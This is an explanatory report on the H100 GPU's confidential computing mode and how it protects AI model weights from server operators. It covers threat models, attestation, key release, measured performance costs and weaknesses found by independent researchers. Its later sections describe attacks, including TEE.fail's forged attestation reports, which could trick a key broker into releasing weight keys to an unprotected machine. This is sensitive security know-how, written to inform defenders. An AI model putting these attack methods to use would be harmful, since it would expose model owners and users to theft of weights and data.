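# Confidential computing on the NVIDIA H100 and the protection of model weights in use

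## What is the H100's confidential mode meant to protect, and from whom?

The NVIDIA H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that data centres use to train and run large AI models. It was the first GPU with a confidential computing mode, which NVIDIA designed to hide the code and data on the chip from the people who run the server. For an AI developer, the most valuable data is usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

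Encryption protects weights well enough on a disk or a network, but not while the model is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that running a model means doing arithmetic on its inputs and weights, which requires their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet fast enough for large models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted in memory, and on an ordinary server the host can read that memory. The host here means the server's administrators and its own software, including the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, could copy the weights while the model was answering questions.

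The Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware and software vendors under the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE) whose identity can be verified. A TEE is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. Verification is done through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of its identity and of the firmware and settings it is running, and a remote party checks the report before sending any secrets. The hardware basis matters because whoever controls the operating system can switch off a barrier made only of software. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), the Consortium excludes software-only versions from its scope.

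On server CPUs, the usual form of TEE is the confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the aim as shrinking the set of components a user has to trust. The user still has to trust the hardware and the software inside the protected environment, but no longer has to trust the boot firmware, host operating system or hypervisor.

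Confidential virtual machines originally protected data handled by the CPU, but not data sent to a GPU. The CPU treated the GPU like any other device in an untrusted machine and blocked it from the confidential virtual machine's memory. Large models need GPUs, so anyone running one had to send the weights outside the protected area. The H100's confidential mode extends that area to include the GPU.

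### From film playback to the H100

The idea for the H100's confidential mode came from copy protection for video. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a locked area of memory for the decoded frames of protected films. The display engine could send these frames to the screen, but any other part of the chip that read from the area would fault if it tried to write outside it. When confidential computing appeared on CPUs, a few NVIDIA engineers wondered whether the same method could protect computation.

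Ampere, the chip generation before the H100's Hopper, could partly protect data in use. New firmware set up a locked area for computing. Only one security microcontroller could read from that area and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote. Any other part of the chip that tried to do this faulted. The engineers called the feature Ampere Protected Memory so that nobody would mistake it for full confidential computing. It kept data confidential but not code, and it didn't protect the integrity of either, so an attacker could still tamper with a computation and make it produce wrong answers. It would presumably have hidden a model owner's weights but not the program that used them. NVIDIA built a prototype and tested it with Microsoft in a private preview on Azure.

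Closing the gaps took new hardware, which the engineers asked for late in the H100's development and got. The finished chip has a root of trust on the die, a fixed starting point from which it checks its own firmware. It also has a protected region of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls. One firewall blocks the CPU from reaching the region over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. Another blocks neighbouring GPUs from reaching it over NVLink, the connection between GPUs.

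The H100 went on sale in late 2022, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential computing vendor Edgeless Systems, but nobody could use its confidential mode until NVIDIA released an early-access version of the software in July 2023. In NVIDIA's white paper on the mode, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) cautioned that early versions might not support all of the paper's claims and advised developers to use only representative data and code with them.

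General release followed in 2024. The white paper's general-release edition is dated February, and McDowell's analyst note, *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (2024), puts the feature's availability in the last week of April. At that point NVIDIA supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. Protected PCIe, a mode for eight H100s together, became generally available later.

### The attacker

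A security claim needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker it assumes. The fullest threat model for the H100 comes from outside NVIDIA, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. The study assumes a powerful attacker.

The attacker is in roughly the position of a cloud company that has turned against its customer, or of someone who has taken over that company's systems. The attacker may control the server's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, read the host's memory, and watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU. They may also change the GPU's settings, either from the host or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to administer servers remotely. They may load different firmware onto the GPU, move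 it from one confidential virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot.

The threat model excludes denial of service and what NVIDIA calls sophisticated physical attacks. The GPU cannot stop the operator from cutting the power or refusing to start the virtual machine. As an example of a sophisticated physical attack, Gu and colleagues give opening the chip package to probe the connections or memory inside.

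NVIDIA intends the mode to defeat some physical attacks. Nertney lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and gives the example of an interposer, a device fitted between two components to record the data that passes. An interposer on the PCIe connection should capture only encrypted data. Inside the GPU package, however, the weights are unencrypted. The H100's compute engines work on unencrypted data, and NVIDIA leaves the memory in the package unencrypted because it considers that memory safe from everyday attack tools. So if an attacker has physical possession of the machine, the secrecy of the weights depends on how hard it is to open the package without destroying it. Gu and colleagues think this is very hard, with a high chance of permanent damage to the silicon.

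It is less clear whether confidential mode is meant to protect against side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that leak from a chip as it works. The white papers do not exclude them, and they describe countermeasures. For example, confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an observer could infer from them what a program is doing. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its current documentation, lists side channels and physical attack among the things confidential computing does not protect against. The documentation is the safer guide, partly because the GPU mode cannot run without a confidential virtual machine and has that machine's limits. Intel and AMD both exclude side channels and sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

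Gu and colleagues also conclude that an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine does not need to attack the H100. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full power to configure the GPU.

### What NVIDIA claims

NVIDIA's technical claims are fairly narrow. The host should not be able to read or alter the code and data in the virtual machine, and an attacker who places an interposer on PCIe or on the server's main memory should learn nothing. These protections cover the model weights, which count as data. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) repeat these goals for the H100 and for Blackwell, the next generation, in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the current edition of the white paper. The protection of main memory depends on the CPU, since Intel's or AMD's technology encrypts it.

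NVIDIA also promised in 2023 that existing programs would need no changes "in most cases". The qualification was fair, because at least one programming call, which gives the GPU direct access to a program's ordinary memory, returned an error in confidential mode. NVIDIA's current product page has a heading that reads "No Code Changes", but further down the company says that "many supported workloads" can run unmodified.

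Other loose wording matters more for security. In the same 2023 post, NVIDIA listed "physical attacks" as in scope, without the word "basic". In *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, a post from the same year, it wrote that a TEE blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers". That claim is too strong, because NVIDIA's own threat model does not cover an attacker with physical access and a laboratory. In a later announcement about Apple's use of the technology, NVIDIA promised that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. Apple's system as a whole may achieve that, but the hardware cannot achieve it alone. According to the *Trust & Threat Model* page, the technology does not stop an application from logging its users' requests.

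The white papers have needed correction too. In 2023 Nertney named NVLink beside PCIe as a connection an attacker might tap, and wrote that everything entering or leaving the GPU must therefore be encrypted. The 2025 edition omits NVLink from that passage, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that when eight Hopper GPUs work together, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. The 2023 paper also described NVIDIA's software as replacing worn-out encryption keys automatically. NVIDIA's release notes for the general release listed that feature as missing and told users to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to get new keys. Neither discrepancy breaks the basic design, but a developer who relied on the 2023 paper alone would have expected protections that the H100 did not have.

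### Who wants what

A deployed model usually involves the company that owns the model, the customer who owns the input data, and the operator who owns the servers. These three parties often don't trust one another, and they want different things from confidential mode.

A model owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two. It also wants to know that the software receiving the weights is the software it approved, which attestation lets it check. The owner ships the weights encrypted and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only after checking the attestation reports.

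Many data owners care little about the weights and mainly want to hide their own prompts and documents from the operator, and often from the model owner as well. NVIDIA describes a resulting commercial deadlock in which frontier AI labs protect their models by serving them from the cloud, while many businesses want to process their data only in places they control.

The operator mostly wants to be able to tell the other two parties that it cannot see their secrets. It also has to worry that a customer's virtual machine might contain malicious code, a concern NVIDIA raises in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. Confidential mode does little about that. The operator still relies mostly on the ordinary barriers between a virtual machine and its host, and it has one fewer way to detect malicious code because it cannot read the customer's memory.

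Confidential mode also protects a data owner from the operator but not, by itself, from the model owner. It keeps the host out of the virtual machine but treats whatever is inside as trusted, and the model owner often put it there. NVIDIA's documentation lists a malicious machine image from the model provider as a threat that the technology does not address. To be protected from the model owner too, the data owner needs some way to know what the approved software does, such as reading the source code or paying an auditor to read it. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, faced this problem in September 2026 when it announced that its Model Vault service would hide customers' data even from Cohere. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak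 anything.

Model weights are hardest to protect when the model is installed on the customer's own premises, where the customer both owns the data and operates the server. The customer has unlimited time with the hardware, and a copy of the weights might be worth far more to it than one ruined GPU. The physical attacks that NVIDIA leaves out of scope are a remote risk for a hospital sending records to a large cloud company, but a much greater concern for a developer whose model runs on a customer's server.

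## How do encrypted weights reach the GPU, and what does the protection cost?

A model owner who wants to run a model on someone else's server first encrypts the weights. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the owner also builds and signs the image of the virtual machine that will run the model, and writes a policy listing the hardware, firmware and software that may receive the decryption key. This procedure is part of a reference architecture, or template for building such systems, that NVIDIA last updated in June 2026.

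### Starting the GPU

The operator switches on confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resetting the GPU. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the GPU's firmware wipes the memory and any old keys, sets up the firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection. Changing the mode requires another reset. There is also a developer mode, in which the driver goes through the same steps with the protections off. A dishonest operator could choose developer mode, so the attestation report records which mode is active.

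The H100 boots only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Much of the boot process is secret, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from NVIDIA's open-source driver, its patents and an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. First, permanent boot code in the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU, checks the signature on that processor's own firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The driver then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The host can alter this firmware as it passes through ordinary memory, but the Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature before starting it, and any alteration would make that check fail.

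The firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures a GPU. Some registers stay open so that the operator can still perform tasks such as resetting the GPU. To count them, Gu and colleagues read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which the host sees the registers, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, while 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. The GPU also restricts its own compute engines, which fault if they try to reach memory outside the protected region after touching it. The copy engines, which move data in and out of the region, encrypt whatever leaves.

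Once PCIe is open, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU System Processor use a key exchange to establish a shared master secret, from which they derive all their other keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these derived keys, 32 of which belong to the H100's eight copy engines. Each engine has two pairs of keys, one for applications and one for the driver, and each pair has one key for data going to the GPU and one for data coming back. The other 12 keys protect commands, error reports and the wiping of freed memory.

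### Proving that the GPU is genuine

An encrypted channel is no use if the device at the other end is fake or running the wrong firmware. NVIDIA therefore burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU boots, it derives an attestation key from this identity key and cryptographic hashes of its firmware, called measurements. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU on the user's behalf, sends the GPU a nonce, which is a single-use random number. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU includes the nonce in its attestation report and signs the report with the attestation key. This prevents an attacker from answering with an old report.

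The verifier then checks a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to the identity key and to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the driver supplies part of the chain and a compromised driver could supply a false root. It also queries an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

If the certificates are valid, the verifier compares the measurements in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. The report has room for 64 measurements. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, they cover such things as the fuses that control debugging, the signatures on the firmware and the state of the PCIe firewall. Measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose to measure only the settings that matter most for security.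 If every measurement matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and programs can then run on it.

Almost every part of this check depends on trusting NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service.

### Releasing the key

Software in the virtual machine will handle the weights before the GPU does, but the GPU's report does not identify that software, so the key broker also needs evidence from the CPU. In NVIDIA's procedure, a program in the virtual machine collects the CPU's report, the GPU's report and measurements of the machine's own image, all bound to a fresh nonce. The verifier compares them with the owner's policy and rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, an unapproved image or a disabled security feature. If everything passes, the broker confirms the requester's identity and sends the key to the virtual machine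 over a secure channel. Independent researchers have examined the separate problem of how firmly the evidence ties a particular GPU to a particular virtual machine.

NVIDIA has a similar template for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Its broker passes the evidence to a separate attestation service, which can send the GPU's part to a service that NVIDIA runs. The virtual machine receives a token and exchanges it for the key. Schambach and colleagues warn that in Kubernetes setups, an administrator may be able to open a command line with full rights inside the confidential virtual machine. Their own system, EnclaveX, releases keys only to an application whose code it has measured, and it disables the functions for dumping the virtual machine's memory.

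The example validation in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* used key-management software from the security company Fortanix. It ran on servers with AMD CPUs and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, not on H100s.

### From the virtual machine to the GPU

The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights into its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the weights have to pass through the staging buffer, which the host can also read. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the transfer. When a program copies data to the GPU, NVIDIA's CUDA library encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a tag for detecting changes, and places the result in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to the protected region. According to Gu and colleagues, channels that use the same copy engine share its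 keys, but each channel has its own counters, one for each direction. The virtual machine and the GPU each keep a copy of the counter, which goes up by one with every transfer and is an input to the encryption. If the host resends an old block, the counter no longer matches and the check fails.

The weights then sit unencrypted in the H100's memory. Many descriptions of the chip get this wrong. Spheron, a GPU rental company, tells customers that the H100 encrypts every write to its memory. NVIDIA itself has described Hopper GPUs as running "memory-encrypted AI workloads", which is true of the CPU's memory but not the H100's. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, counts the unencrypted memory as a security disadvantage of the H100 compared with confidential computing on CPUs. At this stage, the weights' protection comes from the firewall,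 the wiping of memory at each reset, and the difficulty of getting inside the chip package.

### Where the time goes

Unencrypted memory lets the GPU read the weights and do arithmetic at normal speed. The overhead of confidential mode comes mainly from communication between the CPU and the GPU.

Large transfers are slow because the CPU has to encrypt them. Tan and colleagues copied 32-megabyte blocks to an H100 and found that encryption cut the speed from 55.3 to 5.8 gigabytes per second. At those rates, a 60-gigabyte model takes about ten seconds to copy instead of one. The delay hardly matters if the model is loaded once and runs for days. Faster CPUs help only a limited amount. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the newer B200. They found that the encryption for each GPU ran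 on roughly one CPU core at a time, and that using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed of copying to the GPU by almost half.

Kernel launches cause a different kind of delay. A kernel is a small program that the CPU tells the GPU to run, and in confidential mode each of these commands travels through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode increased the time per launch on a B200 from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step can take nearly 200 launches. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, confidential mode increased the time per step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and reduced the number of tokens produced per second by a third.

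Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches as a "CUDA graph" and submitting them together. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode was 2.41 times slower without a graph and only 1.04 times slower with one. Asad and Grunseid conclude that the time added to text generation equals the number of launches times 12 microseconds. In their own test without a graph, however, the added time was about 20 microseconds per launch. Still, the difference between the results with and without a graph is good evidence that launches cause most of the slowdown.

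Confidential mode can also stop the CPU and GPU from working at the same time. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the previous one. In confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy back to the CPU to finish. With the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, Qwen3-8B lost 34–39% of its throughput on a B200. A patch that hands the copying to a separate worker brought the time per token back to normal. On a patched server, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% as the number of simultaneous requests varied. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

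### NVIDIA's figure of 98%

In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at "up to" 98% of normal performance, based on tests of its Blackwell Ultra system, the HGX B300, rather than the H100. The tests ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B using SGLang with changes that reduce the overhead of confidential mode. Throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, and by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 tests. The largest loss came with prompts of about 1,000 tokens; with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. NVIDIA lists time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, among its measurements but omits it from the results table, although confidential mode often causes its largest slowdown there.

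Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, got similar results with well-tuned software. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% on four B200s and about 3% on eight. The loss rose to about 14% when the answers were 256 tokens long. For training on eight B200s, the loss was larger, at 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data and Blackwell encrypts the traffic between them. So NVIDIA's figure is plausible for a large model on Blackwell with the right software, but it is a poor estimate for an H100.

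### Independent tests on Hopper chips

The smallest slowdowns reported for the H100 come from tests that keep one model in the GPU's memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, using the serving program vLLM, and lost 4.4–7.5% of throughput. The loss shrank as they used longer prompts or processed more requests together, because the GPU then did more work for each exchange with the CPU.

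*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also used vLLM on an H100. With one request at a time, confidential mode reduced throughput by 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.6% for Phi-3-14B. The wait for the first token grew by 18–19% for both. Llama-3.1-70B showed no measurable loss, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the overhead shrinks as models grow. But their 70B model was very slow with or without confidential mode, at about 2.5 tokens per second, or 400 milliseconds per token. Confidential mode added about half a millisecond per token to the 8B model, and the same delay would be too small to detect in the 70B model. A faster 70B setup might well show a loss.

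*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) found higher overhead in tests of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode increased both the time to the first token and the time to the full answer, by about 21% for Mistral and 27–30% for Qwen. The paper also reports throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them as a percentage of confidential-mode throughput. Measured against normal mode, as in most other studies, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%.

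The latency figures probably reflect long queues more than delays on the chip. Wang and colleagues sent ten Mistral requests per second, but in a separate test the same setup completed only about 1.5 per second even with confidential mode off. Requests must have piled up, and the average wait for a first token was around 280 seconds without confidential mode. In an overloaded system, a modest loss of throughput makes everyone wait longer. A lightly used server might show a much smaller increase in latency.

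The larger model lost more, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the GPU does little arithmetic between launches. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, so this is a guess. They suggest setting aside 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar H100 servers.

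Schambach and colleagues measured an even larger effect on the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with NVIDIA's optimised software, TensorRT-LLM, on prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests, falling to 35.0% for batches of 64. These percentages also seem to use the confidential result as the base, because the time between tokens rose by only 73.9% and 35.2%. Relative to normal mode, the throughput losses would be about 39% and 26%. Fast software and short prompts may explain much of the effect, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total time when the GPU finishes each step quickly.

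The biggest losses occur when the weights don't stay on the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran three models of 7–8 billion parameters in turn on one H100, loading each one when requests for it came in. Throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode than in confidential mode, so confidential mode lost about 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered about 70% of requests in time in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode.

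Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs about 132 gigabytes of memory, on an H100 with 80. The software therefore had to keep part of the model in the CPU's memory and fetch it repeatedly. Encrypting these transfers cut throughput by up to 88.2%. Their solution, PipeLLM, predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is still busy. Across models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, this kept the loss below 19.6% without changing the hardware or the serving software.

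## What weaknesses have independent researchers found?

Outsiders can inspect only part of the H100's confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, which runs inside the virtual machine's operating system, but keeps the GPU's firmware and most of CUDA closed-source. Gu and colleagues, who reconstructed the boot process, did the most extensive testing of whether data stays protected as it moves between the CPU and the GPU.

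### Traffic between the CPU and the GPU

Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, and they gave one GPU to a confidential virtual machine running under SEV-SNP. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the messages and the keys that protected them. They couldn't do this with the closed-source parts of CUDA, so they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy and watched the calls. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a dishonest operator would.

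The firewall largely worked as NVIDIA says it does. Of the 4.2 million register addresses scanned, about 333,000 returned a value with confidential mode off, but only the 1,042 mentioned earlier did with it on. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what those 1,042 registers are for and why they have to stay accessible. The scan only read the registers, so it can't show whether the host could do harm by writing to them.

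The driver and the GPU exchange data along six paths, each with its own format and keys. Gu and colleagues found that the contents were generally encrypted, but some of the information around them was not.

| Data path | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers, message lengths |
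| Memory transfers through the same processor | Contents | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically | Contents and most of the queues | Queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping of freed GPU memory | Commands, against tampering only | The commands themselves and the signals that report completion |
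| CUDA programs and their data, including weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The driver commands are the most worrying of the five paths with results. An observer can often infer the type of command from the length of the message. The host can also change the unencrypted pointers that mark the next message in the queue. Gu and colleagues say this might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't report doing it. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the messages.

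The timing leak is small. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers through the GPU System Processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The host could therefore learn roughly how much data had moved, but not what the data contained.

When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends signed commands to wipe that memory. The host can't alter these commands without detection, but it can forge the signal that the wipe has finished, because the processor that does the wiping can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A forged signal might lead the driver to reuse memory too early. But the old data would still be behind the firewall, so this flaw alone shouldn't let the host read it.

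Weights travel along the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could not assess. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and call OpenSSL, which is consistent with the encrypted transfers that Tan and colleagues described in their work on PipeLLM. But the code that prepares the data and launches GPU programs is closed, and Gu and colleagues label their account of how it protects the details of each launch as speculation. They did not read any weights in their experiments, nor did they establish that all data on that path is safe.

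Before confidential mode existed, researchers had reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. Gu and colleagues think this is now much harder because both connections carry encrypted data.

Gu and colleagues disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper mentions no reply. It describes one change in NVIDIA's newer drivers, which have two separate keys for wiping memory. One is still unused, and the researchers suggest that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the wiping commands.

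The study covers a single H100 with two driver versions. The researchers' server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they could discuss the unencrypted NVLink traffic only in theory. The recent performance studies don't address these limitations. Asad and Grunseid, for example, assume that Blackwell's confidential mode is secure and measure only its performance overhead.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that a program on one GPU can learn about a language model on another by timing its own reads of the server's main memory. The program estimated the length of the model's answers very accurately (rank correlation 0.99) and could often tell whether the model had refused a request. The attack works only when the model sends data steadily to main memory, and a production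 setup with bursty traffic leaked too little to exploit. Song and colleagues demonstrated it between ordinary processes, not between confidential virtual machines. Encryption does not hide when data moves, so a similar leak in confidential mode is plausible. It would threaten the privacy of users' conversations more than the weights.

### Flaws in the CPU's protection

The H100 inherits the weaknesses of the confidential virtual machine that controls it. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers from 2022 to 2026 on security flaws in the CPU technologies, eight about AMD's SEV-SNP and four about Intel's TDX. Some of the attacks use only software. CacheWarp causes errors inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, and Heckler uses malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event.

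An attacker who used such a flaw to take over the virtual machine could copy the weights there without attacking the GPU. The takeover would also make known attacks on the GPU more useful. Researchers have found ways to inject code into NVIDIA GPUs and to spy on other programs through shared caches, but these attacks usually require the attacker and the victim to share direct access to the GPU. Confidential mode normally denies the host that access.

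AMD and Intel can fix many software flaws with updates to firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. A model owner benefits only if its release policy rejects machines that lack these updates.

### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

The owner also has to know that the two attestation reports describe parts of the same system. The security company CENSUS examined this on early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and H100s. Intel's Trust Authority service can check both reports in one request, but CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that the combined check did not work there at the time because of compatibility problems.

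The CENSUS team therefore linked the reports by hand. A program in the virtual machine created a new key pair and a certificate, and put a hash of the certificate in the CPU's report together with a nonce chosen by the client. After checking the report, the client opened an encrypted connection using that certificate, which confirmed that the connection was to the virtual machine it had just verified. The client then requested the GPU's attestation result over the same connection.

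This method works if the virtual machine is genuine and runs approved software, because that software can be trusted to query the GPU it is using. It provides no independent proof that the GPU belongs to the virtual machine. A service that checks both the CPU and the GPU doesn't necessarily provide that proof either. Intel's documentation describes collecting "independent evidence" for each, and allows the GPU to be on a remote server. A token containing both results shows that both checks passed, but doesn't by itself show that the two chips are connected.

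CENSUS found a related gap in the GPU's report, which covers the firmware but not the driver that loads the firmware and sets up the encrypted channel. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange even if the GPU's report was valid, so the owner has to check the driver through the CPU's measurements of the virtual machine.

Some of those measurements are hard to interpret. Google let customers check that the virtual machine's boot firmware was the version it had signed, but did not publish the firmware's source code. Outsiders also could not rebuild Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, to confirm that its measurement matched a known program. CENSUS thought it unlikely that Intel would sign a false report, but warned that Intel is technically able to. It found that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended.

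### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the CPU's report. They placed a recording device between the CPU and its DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

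The device records only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it directly but can recognise when a value repeats. If a program handles a secret key in small steps, with only a few possible values at each step, those repetitions can reveal the key.

Intel's earlier PC processors had stronger memory encryption. Intel gave up some protections, including tamper detection, when it raised the maximum encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing CPUs, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

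On an Intel server that Intel's own service rated as fully trusted and up to date, the researchers extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation reports. They could then sign a report describing any virtual machine, from any CPU, without running a protected virtual machine. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to stop the host from reading encrypted memory, but it blocks only software on the host and doesn't stop a device attached to the memory.

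The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as if it came from their own, without breaking the H100's cryptography. The nonce in the report proves that a real GPU signed it recently, but does not show where that GPU is or which virtual machine is using it. Normally the CPU's report makes up for this by showing that trustworthy software collected the GPU's report. Once the CPU's report is forged, there is no proof that the GPU is connected to the machine presenting its report.

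The researchers tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines. One hosted Jupyter notebooks (documents containing runnable code), and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

### What a forged report could do to a key broker

The danger to model weights is an inference from Chuang and colleagues' demonstrations, which did not include an attack on a key broker for model weights. Suppose a developer has sent encrypted weights to an operator and left the decryption key with a broker. A dishonest operator with a stolen attestation key could forge a report that it is running the virtual machine the developer approved, and add a genuine report from an H100 elsewhere. If the broker checked only that both reports were valid and matched the policy,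 it would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The operator could then decrypt and copy the weights.

The H100's firewall and encrypted channels would not protect the weights, since the weights would never have to reach a GPU. The attacker could also steal the attestation key from a server other than the one that was supposed to run the model. One compromised machine could be enough until Intel noticed and revoked its key, unless the broker accepted reports only from particular processors.

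Moving to a newer GPU would not remove this risk. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* notice (2025), the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. The H100 servers that CENSUS tested had fourth- or fifth-generation processors, and Asad and Grunseid used a Xeon 6 with their Blackwell GPUs.

Reading the weights directly from the CPU's memory would be a different and probably harder attack. Intel says the researchers' method builds a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. The researchers used it to recover short cryptographic keys, not large files. But their attacks on AMD's processors and on a blockchain system called Secret took keys directly from protected programs, so better protection for attestation keys would not solve the problem on its own.

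### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope. Intel said the research did not change this position, and AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified NVIDIA, Intel and AMD between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings.

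The companies' replies are consistent with their threat models, which assume that someone trustworthy is guarding the server. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. TEE.fail also contradicts NVIDIA's claim that an interposer on main memory would reveal nothing, at least on current Intel and AMD servers.

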